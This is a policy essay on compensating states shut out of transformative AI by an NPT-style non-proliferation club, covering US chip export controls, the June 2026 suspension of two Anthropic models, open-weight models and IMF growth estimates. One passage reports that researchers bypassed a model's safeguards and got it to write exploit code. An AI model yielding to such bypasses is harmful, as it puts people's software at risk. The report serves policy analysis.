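# Compensating states excluded from transformative AI by a non-proliferation club

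## What is an AI non-proliferation club, and whom would it exclude?

An AI non-proliferation club is a small group of states that keep very powerful artificial intelligence for themselves and act together to stop its spread. The idea is still mostly a proposal, although the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. The proposal draws on the nuclear order, in which a handful of states hold nuclear weapons and nearly all the others have promised not to acquire them. Some versions would also compensate the states left outside.

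The technology at issue is transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes economies, armed forces or other large domains of society. It differs from frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, a frontier that moves every few months. Because "transformative" describes a level of effect, a state that never leads the field could still reach that level some time after the leaders do.

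*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts transformative technologies by depth and breadth. Nuclear weapons were deep but narrow because they radically changed warfare and little else. Early information technology was broad but shallow, with small productivity gains across much of the economy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect frontier AI to be both deep and broad, which makes exclusion more consequential than it was for nuclear weapons. A state that forgoes transformative AI may give up gains in industry, medicine, administration and defence, rather than just one kind of weapon.

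### What a club would have to control

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute", which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips. They use these to train a model, and anyone who wants to run it needs its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and stored as a file. A club would start with chips because they are harder to copy or steal than algorithms and data, and few firms can make the best ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of compute for many frontier applications at around $100 million when they wrote. They also note that a single company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

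The club would also have to guard model weights. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running it, so a stolen copy would be useful to a state that could never have trained the model itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes tracking chips and protecting weights, but directs both measures at terrorists and other rogue actors. Its version of non-proliferation does not involve the kind of club discussed here, because it relies on deterrence against rival powers, with each side threatening to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects.

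Control over chips also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with less hardware. According to research that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the compute needed to train a computer vision model halves about every six months. The leaders benefit from the same progress, but an outsider short of chips may be delayed rather than shut out permanently.

### The NPT+ model

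Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version of the club NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It has three components:

- a non-proliferation regime that limits development to a few actors;
- agreements or norms among those few on how they use the technology;
- an economic development component "to compensate actors who are denied the underlying technology".

They add that outsiders might get broad use of the technology through structured access, in which users send requests to a model over a controlled service but never possess the model itself.

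The paper gives the third component, compensation, only a few sentences and specifies no sum, payer or schedule. It argues that because AI has civilian as well as military uses, states outside the club will bear significant economic costs and, "if not appropriately compensated, will protest". It lists this among the pressures that erode non-proliferation regimes over time.

Protest alone doesn't bring down an export control. The paper's argument also depends on member states and their firms being willing to give way because they want to sell to the excluded states. Their pressure grows as the original threat seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, CoCom, the strict committee that had coordinated export controls, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. On this account, an aggrieved outsider is dangerous to the club largely because it is also a customer. There is little support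 for the idea that compensation would relieve this pressure. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a working paper by Stafford and Trager for the claim that formal guarantees to redistribute benefits can induce *some* less powerful states to drop out of a race for transformative AI. They also note that economic transfers may not be enough without security guarantees, since states worry about falling behind others as well as about being poorer.

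Although a club leaves some states out, Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would be much easier to set up than the main alternative, a system of verified limits. Under that system, every state, including the strongest, would accept a cap on AI development and let others check that it complies. They give four reasons. A club can work without the consent of some of the states it affects. It attracts the support of powerful states because it protects their lead, whereas a cap would threaten it. Inspectors can watch goods cross borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country's data centres. A single violation also matters less, just as the tenth state to acquire a nuclear weapon shifts the balance of power far less than the first did.

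They also find no clear historical case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention does not qualify, because it contains no verification provisions and its major signatories regarded biological weapons as a poor addition to nuclear ones.

I think these reasons are fairly convincing about feasibility.

 

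However, these are all reasons why a club is easier for its members. They avoid inspection and keep their lead while the burden shifts to excluded states, so compensation matters more than the few sentences given to it suggest. NPT+ also leaves some of the danger in place. If members keep taking risks to outdo one another, excluding other states only reduces the number of states taking those risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues rate NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option but say it is too soon to choose between it and the alternatives.

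### Signing and not signing

A club can exclude states with or without their agreement. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. A state that signs an AI treaty and makes the equivalent promise not to acquire the technology is a *restricted party*. By contrast, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime coordinate restrictions on their own missile-related exports, and they don't need the consent of would-be buyers. An excluded state that has signed nothing is a *non-party*.

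What a transfer can achieve depends on whether the excluded state is a restricted party or a non-party. A restricted party has made a promise in exchange for benefits, so it can threaten to leave, and it can complain of a broken bargain if the benefits stop. Benefits might make a non-party less eager to build or smuggle, but it has made no promise that the club can hold it to. It may still have a grievance, perhaps a stronger one than a restricted party has, because nobody consulted it.

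Several AI proposals that are easy to confuse with NPT+ would exclude only states that refuse to sign, whereas a restricted party under NPT+ signs and remains excluded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow only parties to own or operate the AI chips and manufacturing capabilities that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise expects states to take part to keep their access to advanced chips. Access to large numbers of these chips, the obvious reward for joining such agreements, may be what an NPT+ club has to withhold.

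Members of the club have reason to care about states outside it, whatever they think those states deserve. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement between the NATO states and China to cap training compute, with some capable countries left outside. In one scenario, a non-signatory that had been well behind acquires enough chips to roughly match the leading signatories and starts building facilities to house them. Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. A single non-party with enough chips could therefore give members reason to abandon their own limits.

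### Three groups of excluded states

Excluded states also differ in what they could do if they refused. The first group is rivals able to build frontier AI. China is the clearest case, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether China would be excluded depends on who forms the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe NPT+ as leaving wide latitude to a few great powers and mention China and the United States together, which suggests that both would be members. A club led by the United States alone would leave China outside, and China would be much harder to deal with than other excluded states.

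Money would probably not satisfy such a rival. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. A rival that halted its own programme would have to worry that the leader would later break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology. The essay raises the possibility that China would attack American data centres to prevent this. A rival would want security, or some control over the leader's most advanced systems, and a club formed to preserve its members' lead will find those the hardest things to give.

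Middle powers, the second group, have useful industries or positions in the supply chain but trail the leaders in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography systems, optics, semiconductor materials and high-bandwidth memory among what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry. It recommends that middle powers seek enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* puts more emphasis on secure access to foreign models, and names overcharging, throttled supply and a complete cut-off as risks for the buyer. A cut-off is plausible, since in June 2026, as Brookings recounts, an American directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic suspended both for all users until the controls were lifted.

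Leicht thinks middle powers can't build frontier AI themselves, because even their most ambitious projects promise only to match the capacity that America had a year earlier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues instead that pooled computing capacity would probably suffice to produce frontier models within a few years, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But it also says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment, and Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht seems closer to the truth about whether middle powers could lead the field. But a club that wants to keep transformative AI from spreading would still fail if a coalition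 reached the necessary level two years late. Middle powers can therefore offer not to build it in exchange for compensation, even if they can never catch up.

The third group is poor states with little prospect of building frontier AI. Many of their people lack the computers, connections and other infrastructure needed to use AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, name digital infrastructure and AI applications for development as promising, low-risk places to start. They also describe a concern that countries may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how it develops. Money alone would not remove that concern, so a poor state would have reason to ask for infrastructure and a voice as well as income. But the club would have little to gain from such a state's promise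 not to build AI that it could not have built anyway.

Some countries fit none of these descriptions neatly. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many advanced chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that they could resent limits. Dennis and colleagues counted companies in the Emirates, France and Canada among those pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025. Assigning a state to a group means judging its options at a particular time, and those options change with its access to chips, money and partners.

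### What counts as compensation

Compensation is a transfer made because a state is denied transformative AI or agrees to forgo it. That reason distinguishes it from other arrangements that may look the same in a budget. Development aid responds to poverty or need, and a donor could give it even if no club existed. Benefit-sharing is broader than either. Dennis and colleagues define it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits, whether by sharing resources such as compute, opening access to AI systems or transferring some of the proceeds. The motives they list include growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage, none of which requires that anyone has lost anything. Ordinary trade is not benefit-sharing. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes the passive spread of benefits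 through markets from deliberate mechanisms for distributing them.

Compensation is most similar to an inducement, or bribe, to join, but an inducement depends on what it takes to get a state to sign, while compensation depends on what the state loses. Suppose, for illustration, that two states each lose 10 units a year by being excluded. The first can't build the technology, so it would recover nothing by refusing the club's offer, and a payment of 1 might be enough to make it sign. The second could recover 8 by refusing and building its own version, so the club must offer it more than 8. Although their losses are identical, the first state ends up 9 units short and the second less than 2. The size of an inducement therefore depends on a state's bargaining power, and poor states have the least.

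Actual proposals often combine compensation with inducement. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses a plan by Cullen O'Keefe for a coalition whose members would share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The benefits are also meant to get more states to adopt the coalition's rules. Combining the two aims is reasonable, but a payment that achieves one may not achieve the other.

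Transfers can be judged by two tests. The first is whether a transfer changes conduct, which depends on whether the recipient would otherwise have built, bought, smuggled or refused to sign. The second is whether it is fair, which depends on what the recipient lost through exclusion and whether the transfer makes up for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues appeal to both concerns. They want compensation to head off protest, and guaranteed access to AI's economic benefits to soften a division into "haves" and "have-nots" that they doubt any NPT+ regime could avoid. A transfer can pass one test without passing the other. A generous grant to a poor non-party might do well on fairness without changing who builds AI, while a security guarantee that persuaded a capable rival to stop would do nothing for the poor state next door.

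## Which states are shut out of frontier AI today?

No group of states yet keeps frontier AI for itself in the way NPT+ describes. The closest equivalent is American export policy, which a single government runs and has changed repeatedly. It restricts China and 21 other countries most tightly. About two dozen more need licences to import advanced chips, and for two weeks in June 2026 no foreign national could lawfully use two of the most capable American models.

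### Chips, from the Diffusion Rule to late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, states under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none, and most of the world would have faced limits on quantity. The rule also created an export control on the weights of certain AI models.

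The Diffusion Rule came closer to a bargain with outsiders than anything since. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its stated purpose included giving countries willing to accept safety and security measures access to the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them. But the rule rewarded countries for guarding the technology properly, and those that met its conditions would have got the means to train advanced AI, which restricted parties under NPT+ give up.

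BIS never enforced the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its terms, and that month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would drop it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from American partners and allies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this combination of aggrieved customers and firms that want to sell to them to erode export controls, but over years. The change of administration may explain the decision to drop the rule as much as the protests do.

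In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), mostly protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China will not take factory capacity away from American users of similar or better chips. The recipient must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. BIS thus opened a route for some sales to the United States' most capable rival, which a club committed to non-proliferation would presumably deny first.

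The next changes tightened the controls. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence requirement dating from 2023 still applies to companies headquartered in China and the other embargoed countries wherever they operate, which the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left unclear (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A company that can't buy restricted chips can still rent computing power from a data centre in another country, so in November BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop such arrangements from getting round the limits on shipments.

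The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or owned from, the embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the owner later uses them this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

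The rule also widens the list of countries that need licences for the chips themselves. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the earlier list at about 40 countries. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted, and it can add more. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities.

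| Home country of the company | Importing advanced chips | Renting them in a foreign data centre |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the other embargoed countries | Licence needed, wherever the company operates; case-by-case review for certain chips to China and Macau | Supplier needs a licence above the equivalent of about 750 H100s |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed (American-owned firms exempt if the exporter reports the sale) | November rule sets no limit |
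| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, except among preapproved entities | November rule sets no limit |
| Other countries on the older list | Licence needed | November rule sets no limit |
| Most of the world | No licence for the destination | November rule sets no limit |

Most states therefore fall in the bottom row. American law does not stop them from buying chips, though many could not afford a frontier cluster. The rules also burden some countries that are not adversaries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status under the new manufacturing rules, so those without the other kind face immediate disruption.

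The rental control may not last in this form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant exception to that advice and notes that BIS had lobbied for a new statute, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule is open for public comment until January 2027.

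BIS used the same rule to repeal most of what remained on paper of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for AI model weights. The United States ended 2026 with a long, detailed list of who may have chips but no export category for the models trained on them, although the events of June had shown that it can restrict a model without one.

### The two models withdrawn in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models.

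The directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

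The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The letter it had received contained no specific details.

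Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). The public in every country had lost access to Fable 5 for a little under three weeks.

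Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 waited longer. After the export controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to more of its domestic and international partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it was unclear whether the European Union would be among them. Even without export controls, foreign organisations' access depended on what Anthropic and the US government agreed.

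The directive applied to foreign users without distinguishing allies from rivals, so it would have covered a Japanese hospital as well as a Chinese defence company. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Nobody appears to have offered them compensation for the interruption. In exchange for the return of its models, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the American government earlier access to new models that might affect national security. These concessions addressed the government's worries about misuse, and foreign users gained from them only by getting the service back.

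The White House used a softer method to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with a similar result. It asked the company to limit the first release to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The request shut out most Americans along with most foreigners. A staged release resembles a safety precaution more than a club's monopoly, since it separates vetted from unvetted users and the developer means to widen access later. The two can still feel similar to a foreign government, because it has no say in who counts as vetted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported both restrictions together as decisions taken in Washington.

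### How open-weight models weaken exclusion

These restrictions work only on models that stay on their developer's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. No government can then switch the model off, even with a directive like the one of 12 June.

The Fable 5 episode is a small test of how much this matters. Anthropic found that many less capable models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, and The Decoder names Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among them. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that has generally published its models' weights. On this evidence, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could have got from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, which concerns a handful of simple vulnerabilities and doesn't show that Kimi could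 replace Mythos 5. Gold notes that experts regard Mythos 5 as unprecedented in how quickly it can exploit such flaws.

Open weights shorten the delay a club can impose. If Chinese developers publish their best work promptly, the delay would be roughly the seven-month lead that Finke attributes to American models. A delay of that length may be valuable to a club that wants to stay ahead, but it is nearly useless to one that wants to prevent transformative AI from spreading at all.

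Two things limit how much freely released models help excluded states. Running a large model for a whole economy takes many chips, so a state under chip controls might have the model but be able to serve only a fraction of its people. Publication is also voluntary. A Chinese company, or the Chinese government, could decide that its next model is too valuable or too dangerous to release, and states that had come to rely on free Chinese models would have no more claim to access from China than they have from the United States.

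### A coalition open to those who qualify

The fullest proposal for turning American controls into a real club is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that lost its models. It calls for a global coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate their rules on dangerous models, defend one another, and deny the supply chain to adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to widen its export controls and allied governments to adopt matching ones, which implies that the controls are not yet the joint effort a club would need.

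Amodei wants to make membership of the coalition "more and more attractive" and staying outside less and less so. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries once they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The testing regime he wants at home would be part of the package. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as third-party testing of powerful models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, with the government able to block models that fail. Amodei writes that, ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

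Amodei's coalition, like the draft treaty that would deny chips only to states that refuse to sign, has no restricted parties. Its members get the chips and give up only their freedom to use AI in certain ways. The benefits are meant to induce states to join and to leave those that stay out worse off. The essay mentions developing countries in only one sentence, about how coordination could help bring them AI's benefits, in a passage on spreading those benefits within the coalition. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects to the division into two camps. A narrower problem is that the scheme has no clear place for a poor state that threatens nobody but fails the coalition's standards. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter limits on their chips, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully, though not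 to dismiss it.

The non-proliferation component of NPT+ exists in part, for chips more than for models, and under one government. Agreed norms among the holders are still a proposal, and there is no compensation. BIS accompanied its November rule with a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", but that is an offer to sell. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and having their companies added to the Entity List, which subjects exports to named foreign organisations to licensing. BIS has not asked any of the states on its lists to promise not to build frontier AI. None of them is party to a bargain whose terms it could invoke if the limits tightened again.

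## What would excluded states lose?

An excluded state could lose four things: profits and tax revenue from owning AI developers, productivity gains from using AI, military and bargaining power, and security against a sudden loss of access. Structured access to the club's models would mainly restore the productivity gains.

| Loss | With full structured access | If the club withholds access | Who has most to lose |
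|---|---|---|---|
| Profits and tax revenue from AI developers | Remains | Remains | Rivals, and middle powers that could have built their own models |
| Productivity gains from using AI | Mostly disappears, if prices are reasonable and users can adapt the models | Appears in full | States with the electricity, skills and industries to use AI widely |
| Military and bargaining power | Remains, but shrinks if armed forces get access too | Grows | Rivals, then middle powers |
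| Security against being cut off | Remains, and grows as the state comes to rely on the service | The cut-off has already happened | States with no second supplier |

These losses overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, if a developer overcharges a foreign hospital, part of the hospital's productivity gain becomes the developer's profit.

### What access leaves in place

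A developer's profits go to its owners, and much of the tax on them goes to the government where the developer is based. An excluded state could still tax local firms that grow richer by using AI, and it could buy shares in AI developers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that middle powers invest heavily in the leading AI companies once they list on stock markets, in return for guaranteed access. Owning shares would give a state some of the profits but little of the tax revenue.

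Poor states would lose much less in profits from frontier AI companies, because most of them would not have had such companies anyway. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), advancing the AI frontier is out of reach for most developing countries in the near term.

A state's military and bargaining power depend on its position relative to other states, so it could become richer and still find it harder to refuse a stronger state's demands. Forethought wants middle powers' armed forces to have access to AI comparable to that of American forces. That would help an ally, but the supplier could watch how foreign forces used the service, or cut them off during a war it opposed. A rival such as China could hardly rely on such access for its defence.

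A restricted party gives up its own attempt to build transformative AI when it signs, whereas a non-party's loss depends on how well the club's controls work.

### How much GDP is at stake

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have published the most useful estimates. These estimates measure the effects of AI in general, and none measures the effects of exclusion by a club. They also cover only productivity and the resulting growth, not power or security.

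Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from earlier research on the United Kingdom, which found that AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then adjust the British figure for each region:

*regional gain = British gain × (regional preparedness × exposure) ÷ (British preparedness × exposure) × access*

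Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that AI could affect strongly. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 when a region can get AI technology freely. Cerutti and colleagues put the gains that result from these three factors into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. The table gives the extra GDP, in percent, after ten years when every region has full access.

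| Region | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Other advanced economies outside the EU and Switzerland | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries even though no country is excluded. Raising poorer countries' preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in their group narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Much of the divergence between rich and poor countries would therefore happen without a club, so it would be unfair to make a club compensate for all of it.

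In another run, which comes closer to measuring exclusion, Cerutti and colleagues cut access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, to represent export restrictions and similar obstacles. GDP gains in those regions fell by about 1 percentage point on average. Emerging economies lost more than low-income countries, which were already less able to use the technology.

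That percentage point doesn't measure what a state would lose if a club excluded it. The halving is an assumption, and Europe, Japan and South Korea keep full access in the model, though NPT+ could exclude them too. The restrictions took away about a third of the affected regions' gains. If the EU and Switzerland lost a similar share, the loss would be roughly 1.5 percent of GDP, but this is a crude extrapolation. The model also has no foreign ownership of companies, so it can't show profits flowing from users in one country to a developer's shareholders in another.

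Even in the high case, AI adds only about as much to productivity growth as information technology did in the United States between 1995 and 2006, about half a percentage point a year. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect frontier AI to change economies more deeply than early information technology did, so the IMF figures probably understate what a state would lose by forgoing transformative AI, perhaps by a lot. Economists disagree widely even about ordinary AI. Cerutti and colleagues cite two studies that use the same framework but estimate ten-year productivity gains of 0.7 and 6.8 percent.

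There is more agreement about who gains most. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, examines 56 economies and 16 industries. It finds that generative AI is likely to benefit advanced economies more in the short run, because they have more knowledge-intensive industries and are better prepared.

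### Why the poorest states may have little to lose yet

In sub-Saharan Africa, local conditions currently limit the gains from AI far more than any foreign restriction does. In *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper published in July, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) estimate AI's effect on productivity sector by sector. They multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the adoption rate and the savings on each task, then weight the results by sector size and add them up. To get from productivity to GDP, they add the investment that the productivity gain would bring.

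Under current conditions, AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2 percent and its GDP by 0.4 percent over ten years. About four-fifths of jobs involve work that today's AI hardly affects, and fewer than 10 percent of people use it. Around half the population lacks reliable electricity. With much faster adoption and better infrastructure, AI could raise productivity by 2.1 percent and GDP by about 4 percent.

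Estimates of the loss a club could impose vary just as widely. Losing AI altogether would cost the region about 0.4 percent of GDP after ten years on the low estimate and about 4 percent on the high one. If the club paid for power stations and internet connections as compensation, a later cut-off from AI would cost the region more.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (August 2026) makes a much bolder claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its conditions are similar to the IMF's: governments must quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. But the paper describes progress in tasks such as diagnosing disease and advising farmers rather than estimating GDP, so nobody could convert its claim directly into a sum owed.

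The World Bank also stresses that off-the-shelf AI is not enough, because how well it works depends on local circumstances. Structured access that only lets people send questions to a fixed model would therefore leave some of the productivity loss. Local developers would need permission and computing power to adapt the model. Schindler and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme finding that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the high-performance computing that research requires.

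### Could outsiders capture most of the gains anyway?

Forethought suggests that states with secure access to AI might lose less than they fear. AI has to be combined with other inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands, to create economic value. The owners of these inputs may keep most of the surplus, meaning the value AI creates beyond what it costs to provide. Makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the surplus, and rival AI companies could undercut one another. Since most of these inputs are outside the United States, much of the surplus could go to other countries.

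Other countries' share of the surplus depends on both how much AI companies keep and where the complementary inputs are. GDP is a rough guide to where those inputs are, and the United States produces about 25 percent of world GDP in Cerutti and colleagues' data. Suppose all the AI companies are American and the surplus they don't keep is spread in proportion to GDP. Other countries would get 60 percent of the total surplus if the companies kept 20 percent, but only 15 percent if the companies kept 80 percent.

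If China, which produces another 17 percent of world GDP, joined the United States in the club, outsiders' share in the favourable case would fall from 60 to about 46 percent. Most of that 46 percent would go to middle powers and the larger emerging economies. The low-income countries and the mostly poor "rest of the world" group in the IMF data together produce only 7 percent of world GDP, so they would receive less than 6 percent of the surplus.

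The argument gets weaker as AI replaces the complementary inputs. Know-how is especially vulnerable, because a model that can do an engineer's job reduces what the engineer's country can charge for that expertise. Factories should keep their value for longer, but robots may come to matter more than factory workers. Brookings reports that China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many robots in operation as Japan. If robots became the scarce input, a large share of the surplus could go to China, a likely club member.

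Forethought itself discusses a possible "industrial explosion" after superintelligence, and its illustration of economic dominance is the United States producing 99 percent of world GDP. The surplus argument seems reasonable for AI that makes existing factories and workers more productive, but it is much less reassuring for AI that can replace them, which is closer to what an NPT+ club would withhold.

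Access also has to be secure. Suppose a country gains 100 from a foreign AI service and would gain 20 from the best alternative. The supplier could charge up to 80 more, in money or political favours, before the country would do better by switching. Competition between developers would normally limit this, but a club that set common terms for access could remove much of it. Forethought proposes that middle powers be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses them, but this wouldn't work if China belonged to the same club.

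### The cost of depending on foreign AI

Brookings warns that a country relying on foreign models, cloud platforms and industrial systems could remain formally sovereign but lose practical control of its infrastructure. Leicht has a similar worry about access to foreign models, as do poor states. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

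The damage from a cut-off could exceed the productivity gains that access had brought. A tax office that has run on AI for ten years may no longer have the staff or the older software it would need to work without it. The June 2026 suspension was too short to show how bad a long interruption would be.

Some middle powers also have supplies that the American AI industry needs, so the dependence is mutual. Forethought would have them bargain openly with these supplies, even by threatening to sell to China instead. Brookings thinks using the supplies to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid, and prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. Restraint may be enough in normal times, but it is weak protection if the United States stops needing its allies. Forethought accepts that this could happen once the United States has superintelligence.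 Most poor states have no comparable supplies to withhold even now.

One way to price this loss is to estimate the cost of becoming less dependent. Brookings thinks a credible middle-power effort in industrial and physical AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the tens of billions that European and national programmes can plausibly provide. Even spending on that scale would give only partial protection. For example, Japan's Noetra initiative, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export law.

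A restricted party might not be allowed to have this protection. Brookings' proposals include shared training runs for large models, and a promise not to acquire transformative AI could rule out the most ambitious of them. In that case, a state that signed would lose its fallback as well as its chance to own the technology. A state that didn't sign could keep working on a fallback for as long as it could get the chips.

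### What should exclusion be compared with?

The same outcome can count as a gain or a loss for an excluded state, depending on the baseline, so nobody can price the loss without choosing one. In Cerutti and colleagues' restricted-access run, emerging economies in Asia still gain roughly 2 percent of GDP compared with a world without AI, but they lose about 1 percentage point compared with a world of full access.

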